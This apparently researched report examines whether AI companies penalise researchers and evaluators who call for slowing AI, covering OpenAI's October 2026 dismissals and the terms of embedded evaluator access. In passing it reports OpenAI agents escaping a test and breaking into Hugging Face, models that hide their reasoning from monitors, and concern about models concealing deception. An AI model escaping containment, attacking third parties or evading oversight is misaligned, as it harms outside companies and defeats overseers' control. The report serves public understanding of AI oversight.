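OpenAI has more reason to be angry with protesters who block its doors than with most researchers. When members of Stop AI blocked the doors in February 2025, police arrested several of them. On 21 November 2025, OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco offices to stay inside because a former member of Stop AI had apparently threatened violence. WIRED reported that the company advised people leaving the building to take off their badges and avoid clothes with its logo. Stop AI said it had cut ties with the man and was committed to nonviolence.

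OpenAI treated these events as matters for the police and its own security staff. Reports of the lockdown don't mention any change in researchers' access. Nine months later OpenAI was letting two outside research groups read internal records of its agents' most serious hack, so the threat evidently didn't lead it to shut out safety researchers as a whole. It might have made the company warier of individuals with friends in the protest movement, but no published evidence shows whether it did.

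### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety. Their case involves a slowdown letter, an outside evaluator and an outside researcher, so it is relevant to nearly every part of the question. The motives are also harder to separate than in the other cases.

Korbak and Balesni wanted AI companies to keep building models whose written reasoning people can read and check. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, they led a paper on the subject, and their co-authors included Wang and leaders from several AI companies. In the summer of 2026, people at these companies were discussing new designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing down less of its reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to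 it in an internal OpenAI channel, and by August he and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says that OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he removed the company's secrets before sending Greenblatt a copy.

In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate and made Korbak its technical contact. METR took on Greenblatt to help read the agents' logs. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes disagreement inside OpenAI over how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, the vice president in charge of research and safety, wanted to keep the company's intellectual property out of view, while Korbak worried that METR would get too little access. He communicated with Greenblatt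 on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI investigators looking for the source called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Some of the three had set their Signal chats with him to disappear. A week later OpenAI fired all three in separate meetings, on 1 October according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

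### The two accounts

OpenAI says it fired the three researchers because they broke clear rules on sensitive information. In a statement on 9 October, it referred to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" the three had published the day before, and said it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*). The company told Forlini (2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It told NPR that each of the three had violated policy more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). It has not said publicly what information they mishandled or who received it.

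Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies having leaked any to The Information. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three add that they had a reason not to leak the Astra story, because it undermined their attempts to get companies to agree on limits. They say OpenAI was still writing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way, and that they followed the norms of the time.

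They also say that OpenAI gave them different reasons, and only orally. Korbak says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR but didn't tell him which messages it meant. He wrote in a post, reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), that talking to METR had been his job, and that he believed OpenAI really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents. Balesni, who called the dismissals "pretextual", says OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations.

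Wang's case is different because OpenAI did not accuse her of talking to an evaluator. She says the company told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. It had given her that access to help with recruiting, and she says she asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it, but they never did. She also says that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with the access itself, which leaves Wang's dismissal the least well explained of the three. OpenAI may have objected to something she did with the access, or its real reason may have been something else.

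### Did Wang's support for a slowdown cost her the job?

Wang is the only one of the three reported to have backed a slowdown. In the summer she signed an open letter by AI company staff asking for government help in slowing the development of the most advanced AI, or "pacing" it, a term she had coined. She also wrote publicly that it was hard to exaggerate the danger of speeding towards AI that improves itself. By her count the letter had 1,386 signatories. The three researchers put the number from OpenAI at 394.

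Hundreds of Wang's colleagues also signed, and the reports of the case don't name any other signatory whom OpenAI dismissed, so it's unlikely that the company fired her simply for signing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had himself endorsed the idea of pacing a few weeks before the dismissals. Still, Wang was more prominent than most signatories, and a company that wanted to discourage a movement would probably fire one or two of its leading members rather than 394 people. The figures count against a general purge, but they don't rule out that her views made managers less forgiving about the email.

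Korbak and Balesni were campaigning mainly for an agreement to avoid one family of designs. This would restrain AI development in one respect, but it is narrower than a slowdown. If OpenAI did fire them for their opinions, it punished advocacy for safety measures that it says it supports.

### Why the record cannot separate advocacy from information handling

Balesni's advocacy largely overlapped with his handling of information, because he was trying to get rival companies to agree not to build opaque models and could hardly do that without talking to people outside OpenAI about how models might be built. He may have said too much and broken a rule in the process. Alternatively, OpenAI may have mistaken his advocacy for a leak, or used the leak inquiry to get rid of him. His meetings with Greenblatt and his dismissal would look the same to the public in all three cases.

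OpenAI had reason to worry about leaks, apart from any wish to silence people, because the designs of its models are among its most valuable secrets. Anthropic, which agreed in the same month to give METR much fuller access, still told its staff not to share model architectures with METR because of the risk of leaks. So OpenAI's concern was evidently not just a pretext, but that doesn't tell us whether the three shared anything they shouldn't have.

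The Signal messages might have shown which account is right, but some of them no longer exist. Their absence fits either account, since someone might want messages to disappear to hide leaks or, as Korbak explained it, as a security precaution. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

Comparing these three with other employees would help show whether OpenAI retaliated. The case for retaliation would be much stronger if some of the other people investigators questioned had also messaged outsiders through unapproved channels, but had never criticised OpenAI and kept their jobs. It would be much weaker if OpenAI had fired non-critics for sending such messages. Only OpenAI knows how it treated these employees, and it says it keeps employment matters private. In a later post, thezvi concedes that there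 can be good legal reasons for that, but he also thinks OpenAI's record has made people reasonably suspicious.

According to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner disputed this account. He said that he had shown three outside researchers a harmless brainstorming document, and that the company really objected to his taking security concerns to its board. He did not advocate a slowdown, and two months later he published a long essay urging the United States to stay ahead in the race for advanced AI. His case suggests that OpenAI reacts strongly when staff go around the usual channels, whatever they think about the speed of AI development.

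Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and they risked losing their equity if they refused. This was a clear attempt to silence critics, whether or not they had a view on a slowdown. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, made the practice public, and the embarrassment quickly led OpenAI to drop it. When OpenAI faced similar criticism for the subpoenas, it defended them.

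### The fear of talking to evaluators

The three researchers wrote that their dismissals were making former colleagues afraid to speak. Korbak said people at OpenAI had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reported that Wang worried staff would be too scared to tell auditors "what's really going on". This evidence is second-hand and comes from people with a grievance. A more direct example came the year before, when Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised the subpoenas and said he was possibly risking his whole career by doing so.

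Both sides agree that OpenAI examined employees' personal phones while investigating their contact with an outside safety researcher, and that it then fired them. Whoever is right about the dismissals, an employee who knows this might well be too afraid to answer an evaluator's questions. Outside researchers would then lose something even if every contract stayed in force, because documents and logs are much harder to interpret without someone to explain them. OpenAI could reduce the fear by saying exactly what staff may discuss with outsiders and through which channels, as the three asked. In its statement of 9 October, OpenAI said it was committed to outside assessors but didn't set out any such rules.

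Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Altman on 29 October and asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked what the three had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They gave the company until 13 November to answer, and a detailed answer could resolve much of the uncertainty.

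The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR, but in November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. By then METR had hired Greenblatt, the man OpenAI's investigators had reportedly suspected. OpenAI did not punish METR, but it may have decided that it needed METR's credibility more than it resented the connection, and it may still keep Greenblatt himself away from its systems.

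### Has any outsider lost model access for backing a slowdown?

There appears to be no public record of an AI company cutting off an outside alignment researcher for campaigning for a slowdown. The nonprofits that OpenAI subpoenaed had criticised its restructuring. Southen and the New York University researchers did lose access, but for their research methods or for what they found. The closest case is Greenblatt, an outsider who had worked on OpenAI's records and had proposed a limit on what companies build. But there is no report that he lost access, and if OpenAI did exclude him, the obvious reason would be its suspicion about the leak. The three dismissed researchers had strong reason to mention any outsider OpenAI had cut off, but in their letter they describe reduced access for auditors only as a possibility and give no example.

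The known cases all involve actions that easily become public. The recipient of a subpoena can post it online, an account ban comes with a notice, and colleagues see when a company walks an employee out of the building. But when a company rejects an application for research credits or doesn't answer an email, it leaves no document explaining why. A researcher who suspects the reason may also keep quiet to protect her chances next time.

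A blacklist could be hard to detect from rejections alone. Suppose that a programme accepts one applicant in ten and secretly rejects everyone who has campaigned for a slowdown. Each campaigner would probably have been rejected anyway. Even if ten of them found that they had all been rejected, this would be weak evidence of a blacklist, because ten equally good applicants who had not campaigned would have about a 35% chance of the same result. It would take 29 rejections in a row before the chance of this happening without a blacklist fell below 5%. The acceptance rate is made up, but many fellowships and jobs in the field are at least as competitive. The companies could check their own decisions for such a pattern, since they know who applied and could look up who had signed which public statements, but nobody outside has both lists.

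## Do people who back a slowdown still get access and jobs?

Some do. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, said publicly in 2026 that AI development should be going much more slowly, and Anthropic and OpenAI kept giving METR access. But she was stating an opinion, not campaigning. The groups that campaign hardest have little or no access to begin with, so their experience can't show whether a company would withdraw access over campaigning.

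### Warnings, pacing and pauses

People can warn that AI is dangerous without calling for a slowdown. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, then wrote on X that Coxon was "correct" and that "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", according to The Business Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. Hubinger put the chance of this above 10% within the next decade, but he didn't ask anyone to slow down. A company can accept such a warning and conclude that careful developers like itself should stay in front.

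The open letter from AI company staff that Jasmine Wang signed is harder to classify. Its signatories wanted Washington to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for "pacing" development later. They did not ask any company to slow down now, Fortune (2026) reported. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune that "they don't want a pause". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thezvi described the wording as deliberate and admired the letter for including about as much as possible without losing signatures.

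Wang is the only signatory known to have lost a job, so company staff can apparently ask for the means to slow AI down later. It is unclear whether they could safely ask their own employer to stop training its next model, and the careful wording of what they signed suggests that some of them wouldn't have tried.

### From OpenAI's critic to its evaluator

Barnes spent three years at OpenAI working on safety and forecasting. She told TIME that she had been one of its most openly critical employees and was "not very good at navigating political things". She thought she would be more comfortable and more effective arguing for safety from outside. She left in the summer of 2022 and started her project alone, under the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. The project became independent as METR in December 2023. By 2024, both OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with it to test their models.

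So OpenAI gave access to an organisation led by someone who had openly criticised it and then left. But TIME describes her criticism only in general terms. Her case is good evidence that OpenAI could work with a critic, but not that it would work with someone who wanted it to stop.

*The situation we are in* (Haggstrom, 2026) reproduces a more relevant statement, which Barnes made in 2026. She wrote that developers were probably on track to build systems capable of causing human extinction, perhaps within a few years, and that they weren't "on top of the basics". In her opinion, any "reasonable" civilisation "would clearly be taking things much more slowly and carefully". She thought that getting the benefits of AI a little sooner was worth little compared with the risk of an irreversible mistake.

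She made no demand of a company or a legislature, but Haggstrom, who agreed with her, called for legislation and binding international agreements. He thought Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI believed that companies could not coordinate on going slower. Because of that remark, the exchange almost certainly took place before 12 September, when Amodei publicly urged the industry to coordinate on going slower.

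From mid-August to late October, Anthropic gave METR about 11 weeks' worth of internal data and let it interview employees, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR called the access unprecedented. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the company had begun this work with METR earlier in the year. Anthropic may therefore have made the offer before Barnes spoke, but it could have cancelled the project afterward and did not.

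METR is hard to drop, though. Barnes complained in the same statement that companies and governments were asking it for more assessments than it could carry out. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast discussion of the September events, refers to METR's "monopoly on trust". A company that broke with METR would have trouble finding anyone whose approval counted for as much. A graduate student who shares Barnes's opinion and applies for API credits doesn't have that protection.

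Anthropic also had little reason to resent Barnes's statement. In June 2026 it had called for a globally coordinated agreement to pause or at least slow the development of new frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). Her case would be much stronger evidence of tolerance if she had made the statement in 2023, when the companies' own statements were further from supporting a slowdown.

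### What the Senate witnesses asked for

On 30 September 2026 a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI agents, prompted largely by the attack on Hugging Face. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) cites the chairman, Josh Hawley, as saying that Altman declined an invitation to testify. Two organisations that depend on AI companies for access sent witnesses.

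Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, was one of them. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026), he writes that he told the senators AI capabilities were outpacing alignment. One of his examples was a task in which Claude had to speed up the code for training a small model. Claude made the code three times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026. Hobbhahn also warned that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse, and proposed four steps to take before models learn to hide their deception.

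This warning shows that Apollo, which relies on companies for early access to their models, was willing to give an alarming account of the technology to politicians considering new liability for those companies. The warning alone doesn't make him a slowdown advocate.

METR's president, Chris Painter, asked the government and the companies to publish more about what frontier models can do, how well safeguards work and what has gone wrong. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*, does not report that Painter asked for a slowdown.

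Daniel Kokotajlo asked senators for a slowdown. He told them he had resigned from OpenAI partly because he had lost confidence in the company and partly to speak more freely. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of their computing power for AI research and development. He said that cutting that to 10%, for example, would "significantly slow down their race towards research automation", and that he thought "the US government should intervene". *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) gives the full speech. A few days later, he repeated his call for a slower pace at a New York City Council hearing, according to RTTNews' *AI Researchers Warn Of Catastrophic Risks During New York City Council Hearing* (2026).

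Painter, whose organisation needs the companies' cooperation, asked for information, while Kokotajlo, who runs a small forecasting nonprofit that can do without it, asked for a slowdown. We would expect this difference if dependence on access makes people more cautious, but also if witnesses stick to what they know, since an evaluator's daily problem is that companies don't disclose enough.

### The campaigning groups

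The Future of Life Institute has kept campaigning since its 2023 pause letter. In mid-September 2026 it organised an assembly in Washington, where Senator Bernie Sanders called for "a pause on advanced AI development" until a new federal regulator had set rules. He also called for a complete ban on superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than any human. Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026) lists politicians of both parties, trade union leaders and religious figures among those attending or due to speak.

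The institute also publishes an AI Safety Index, which grades companies on their safety practices, based partly on a questionnaire that some companies have answered and others have not. The first edition came out in December 2024, long after the pause letter, so the companies that answered knew the institute had campaigned for a pause. But answering is a much smaller favour than giving access to a model, and it may improve the company's grade. A refusal is also hard to interpret, because a company might dislike the campaign, the grading or the extra work. It would be more telling if a company refused the institute but answered similar questions from a body that doesn't campaign.

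The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants much more than a six-month pause. *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, a sympathetic outsider's account, says MIRI aims to "stop AGI research entirely" (AGI is AI with roughly human-level general ability). It also says MIRI expects this to fail but considers every alternative worse. Neither MIRI's work nor PauseAI's depends on inside access to frontier models.

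These groups do need access to politicians, and they have been getting more of it. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* (thezvi) reproduces an account by Nate Soares of MIRI, who described a September meeting with one member of Congress. Others kept joining, until about six had come through, asking questions such as "How much time do we have?"

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, is a rarer case because he has held a position with a company. He became an adviser to Elon Musk's xAI in 2023. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 he called for a pause on training frontier models. It's too early to tell whether he will face any consequences. xAI also seems unlikely to punish him, since Musk signed the 2023 pause letter.

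| Who | Public position on slowing AI | Access or post | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR (Beth Barnes) | 2026: a "reasonable" civilisation "would clearly be taking things much more slowly". An opinion, with no demand attached | Internal models and data at several companies | Anthropic shared more internal data, and OpenAI signed an agreement in November |
| Apollo Research (Marius Hobbhahn) | 30 September 2026: told senators that tools for detecting misaligned AI are getting worse. A warning | Early access to some unreleased models | No known loss |
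| Redwood Research (Ryan Greenblatt, then its chief scientist) | Summer 2026: proposed that companies avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. A narrow limit | Records of OpenAI's agents, during the Hugging Face investigation | OpenAI's investigators reportedly suspected him of a leak, and METR hired him |
| Future of Life Institute | March 2023: asked AI laboratories to pause for at least six months | No known inside access | Some companies answer its questionnaire |
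| MIRI | 2024: wants to "stop AGI research entirely", in an outsider's summary | No known inside access | More meetings with members of Congress |
| PauseAI | Wants an international treaty to pause development | No known inside access | No access to lose |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 30 September 2026: "the US government should intervene" to slow the race | Had resigned from OpenAI in 2024 | Leads a forecasting nonprofit |
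| Jasmine Wang | Summer 2026: signed the letter on being able to "pace" AI | Safety job at OpenAI | OpenAI dismissed her, giving other reasons |
| Dan Hendrycks | November 2026: called for a pause on frontier training | Became an adviser to xAI in 2023 | Too recent to tell |

### Who speaks freely, and who needs access?

In the table, the people with the most access hold the mildest positions. But organisations choose both what they say and whether to seek access, so we can't conclude from this that companies reward mildness.

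Suppose ten groups would all privately welcome a pause. If companies drop anyone who says so, nine might keep quiet and keep their access, while the tenth speaks out and goes without. If companies don't care what anyone says, nine might still say nothing about a pause because their business is testing models, while the tenth campaigns and has no access because it never wanted any. An outsider would see the same thing in both cases: nine quiet groups with access and one outspoken group without it.

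Some organisations have reasons to avoid offending AI companies. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission, because demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly. It is also developing products for monitoring AI agents, so offending AI companies could lose it customers as well as access. METR accepts no payment from the companies, but it uses the model access and free usage they provide.

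These organisations have a motive to keep quiet, but at least some of their researchers seem not to have done so. Barnes's statement was blunt. Stan (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that Sanders's office had billed Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, for the briefing alongside Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. Appearing with a campaigner doesn't amount to endorsing his demands, but a researcher who feared that companies would hold the association against her would probably have stayed away.

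People may also be cautious for reasons unrelated to the companies. On ChinaTalk, the writer Jasmine Sun recalled that more technocratic people in AI safety had hesitated to approach Sanders or the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, partly because they weren't sure whether a mass movement would help or hurt. People with that worry would have held back even if the companies had guaranteed their access.

Employees seem to face the most pressure. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, published interviews with AI company staff about extinction risk, and most of those willing to talk had already left. Thezvi says that current staff are discouraged from speaking, mainly by workplace culture and sometimes by a lack of permission, especially at Anthropic. He cites no documents, and Hubinger's posts show that an Anthropic employee can say alarming things in public, but his claim fits Kokotajlo's explanation of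 why he resigned.

Early access to models would, by contrast, be of little use to MIRI, because much of its technical work was theoretical and its leaders believe the current course ends in disaster whatever testers find. They therefore risk little by speaking out. Their outspokenness doesn't show that companies tolerate critics, nor does their lack of access show that companies retaliate against them.

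### Do employers screen for slowdown views?

There appears to be no public evidence that frontier AI companies or fellowships ask applicants for their views on slowing AI. There is also no documented case of a company refusing to hire someone because she signed a letter. However, an employer could find out who signed without asking, since the signatures are public.

At least one company has kept a researcher who publicly backed a pause. Victoria Krakovna, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute and works on alignment at Google DeepMind, signed the 2023 pause letter and was still publishing research with DeepMind colleagues two years later. By signing, she called for an immediate pause, which challenged her employer much more directly than the staff letter of 2026 did. But she was an established researcher whom her managers already knew, so her case doesn't show whether a stranger who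 had signed would get an interview, which is the more important question for most outside researchers.

If companies do screen, they probably do it informally. A mentor who ranks fellowship candidates might prefer someone who seems enthusiastic about the company, without realising that this amounts to a political test.

Researchers whom the companies turn down can look for work elsewhere. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that Barnes told Business Insider METR has been struggling to hire enough researchers. Such jobs help people who are good at testing models, but are less useful to those whose research requires training large models, because few employers outside the companies can pay for that.

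### Turning the jobs down

Some people who want a slowdown give up these jobs voluntarily. Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google in 2026 because "AI is already progressing too fast" (thezvi quotes his announcement). His team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper. He was not a safety researcher, but safety researchers have been arguing over whether they should resign too.

One argument for leaving AI companies is that their safety teams make a slowdown less likely. If these teams prevent small accidents, the public gets fewer warnings and sees less need for a pause, while the deeper problem remains. Some people add that much of the work merely hides bad behaviour in released models. Others care more about bargaining power and think employees should threaten to resign together now, before AI can do their jobs.

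The chief executive of MATS replied in a long online debate. He admitted he had an obvious interest, since many MATS alumni go on to work at these companies. He thought the less careful companies would cause accidents anyway, and that the next accident might kill people. He added that a pause would need trained researchers and reasonably trustworthy AI tools to use the time well, and that a mass resignation would reduce the supply of both. A member of OpenAI's alignment team advised suspicion of any plan to make things worse now so that they can be better later, arguing that people who try this usually only make things worse.

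One person in favour of leaving replied that declining to prevent a small harm is different from causing it. Another thought that the skills people learn at the companies wouldn't be very relevant to a well-run alignment effort during a pause. The argument about computing power was harder to answer. One participant estimated that the experiments he found most promising would cost tens of millions of dollars per attempt on rented hardware, and asked who else would pay for them.

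The dispute depends partly on what researchers would do instead. Those who leave a company for METR or Redwood stay in safety research and may even regain access to the same company's models, unlike those who leave to campaign. Hardly anyone in the debate claimed that company work was the only useful option, and the MATS chief executive himself ranked METR, Apollo and Redwood among the best places for most experimental safety researchers.

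This debate makes employment figures hard to interpret. If slowdown supporters are rare on company safety teams, companies may be rejecting them, or they may not be applying, or they may be resigning. The movement could also cut some ties itself. One participant wanted MATS to refuse to work with mentors from OpenAI. If it did, its fellows would lose those mentors because of the campaign against OpenAI, even though OpenAI hadn't withdrawn anything.

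### What comparison would be informative?

The most useful comparison would use the companies' own application records. Outsiders could rate past applications for research credits or fellowships without seeing the names, and the company could then check whether people who had publicly called for a slowdown were rejected more often than others with the same ratings. Comparing only applicants would remove most of the distortion from campaigners who never wanted credits or a fellowship.

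Detecting a penalty for campaigning would take a lot of applications. Suppose a programme normally accepts 10% of applicants but only 5% of equally good ones who have campaigned. To have an 80% chance of detecting that penalty at the usual 5% significance level, the comparison would need about 430 people in each group. A small fellowship may not have ever had that many campaigners apply, so several programmes would probably have to pool their records.

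There are too few independent evaluators for a statistical comparison, so a study would have to rely on timing. It could track how each evaluator's access changed between the months before and after its leaders first called for a slowdown, and compare that with changes over the same period for evaluators who said nothing. METR in 2026 is a poor test because the Hugging Face attack increased demand for evaluators at about the same time, and Anthropic was itself calling for a slower pace. A better test would be whether a company renews its arrangement with an evaluator that has asked for something the company publicly opposes, such as a halt to a particular training run.

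## What access did independent evaluators gain in 2026, and on what terms?

Independent evaluators from a few organisations got much deeper access in 2026 than before, but the companies kept the right to remove information from what the evaluators publish. By mid-October, six METR staff were working inside Anthropic with roughly the same access as its own risk researchers. In November, OpenAI agreed to admit people from four organisations on narrower terms. The published terms don't stop evaluators from calling for a slowdown, but the companies kept other powers they could use against an outspoken evaluator.

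### The summer visits to OpenAI

In June 2026 METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR worked through the API, where it could query the finished model and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards, and read the raw reasoning text. It had signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. In METR's exercise earlier that year, the four companies had approved only the disclosure of their non-public information. Communications staff usually protect a company's reputation, so OpenAI could have objected to findings merely because they were embarrassing.

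METR and Redwood Research then each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to test how it monitors its agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two could use internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on site, and the devices OpenAI issued them stayed on the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary ten weeks after the visit ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators had no right to disclose the redactions independently, though they had held that right in some earlier evaluations. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future.

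The investigation of the Hugging Face attack that summer was shorter. Reuters reported that METR and Redwood had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. Researchers inside the company can evidently notice what is missing and ask for it, which is harder with only an API key. OpenAI redacted non-public information from this report too. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

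### Promises and minimum conditions

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for evaluators to work inside AI companies and publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised that OpenAI's evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems, and within days OpenAI also endorsed their "editorial independence".

Six days after Amodei's statement, the AI Evaluator Forum, which publishes a standard for outside evaluations, released an open letter with five conditions that it considered the minimum. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) had more than 100 signatories at first and more than 200 by October. The conditions are roughly these:

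1. Evaluators should be independent and have full editorial control. AI companies should not own them, do other significant business with them or make any payment depend on what they find.
2. Each company should admit several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms of access, and should be able to speak to the company's board without a filter. Any redactions should be time-limited and protect only critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
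4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions, whether through lawsuits or lost funding.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff. Companies may make exceptions for the data of customers and other third parties.

Jacob Steinhardt, who runs the evaluator Transluce, signed the letter, as did a member of METR's policy staff. Both organisations later reached agreements with AI companies, so the conditions were partly a bargaining position for them. Daniel Kokotajlo also signed, less than two weeks before he asked senators to slow the companies down. People who needed the companies' cooperation were evidently willing to sign alongside open critics, at least on access.

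### The dispute over publication

The negotiations went less smoothly than the September statements suggested. Two people familiar with them told Reuters that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. The companies feared that embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. Ideas under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at a competitor at the same time.

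A company's most valuable secrets can also be what outsiders need to know to judge a model's risk. For example, OpenAI had a commercial reason to conceal the technique it reportedly used in Astra, even though the technique made the model harder to monitor. An evaluator who could not mention the technique would struggle to explain why Astra was more worrying than its predecessors.

Anthropic replied that the claim about editorial control, which Reuters had reported, did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. But it partly confirmed the claim by saying that it reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while the two sides established a working relationship.

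OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. But its communications and legal staff had approved METR's entire post in June, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions from their summer visit, so the standard practice either was new or had important exceptions.

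### Anthropic's three tiers

By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed, according to one of Reuters' sources. A week later Anthropic announced three tiers of access. According to Reuters, evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators may challenge in public. The third tier has similar publication rights and adds employee-level access.

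METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. Its six staff have company computers, office space and access to internal systems. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and details of the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say whether it thinks they were justified, provided it doesn't reveal what they covered. METR accepts no payment from AI companies.

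Anthropic's other evaluators have much less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after that review. In September, Anthropic named Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty's work will include adversarial testing and checking whether models behave as intended, but in October the two companies were still deciding what Faculty could see and how it would report. If Accenture does significant other business with Anthropic, Faculty would fail the Forum's test of independence, whatever access it gets.

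Anthropic compared the arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place inside large banks. A security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* objected that big banks get whole teams of examiners and that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He was commenting as an outsider, but the Hugging Face investigators did have too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

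Anthropic used its redaction right on METR's later report about how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Mowshowitz recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR concluded capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The redactions covered some of the findings that had most influenced METR's view of the risk, including its analysis of what might hold the acceleration back. So the public got an alarming conclusion without some of the evidence needed to judge it. Even a redaction right limited to narrow categories can cover the most important part of a report. Readers at least know that something is missing, because METR was free to tell them.

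### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each agreement has its own subject and terms.

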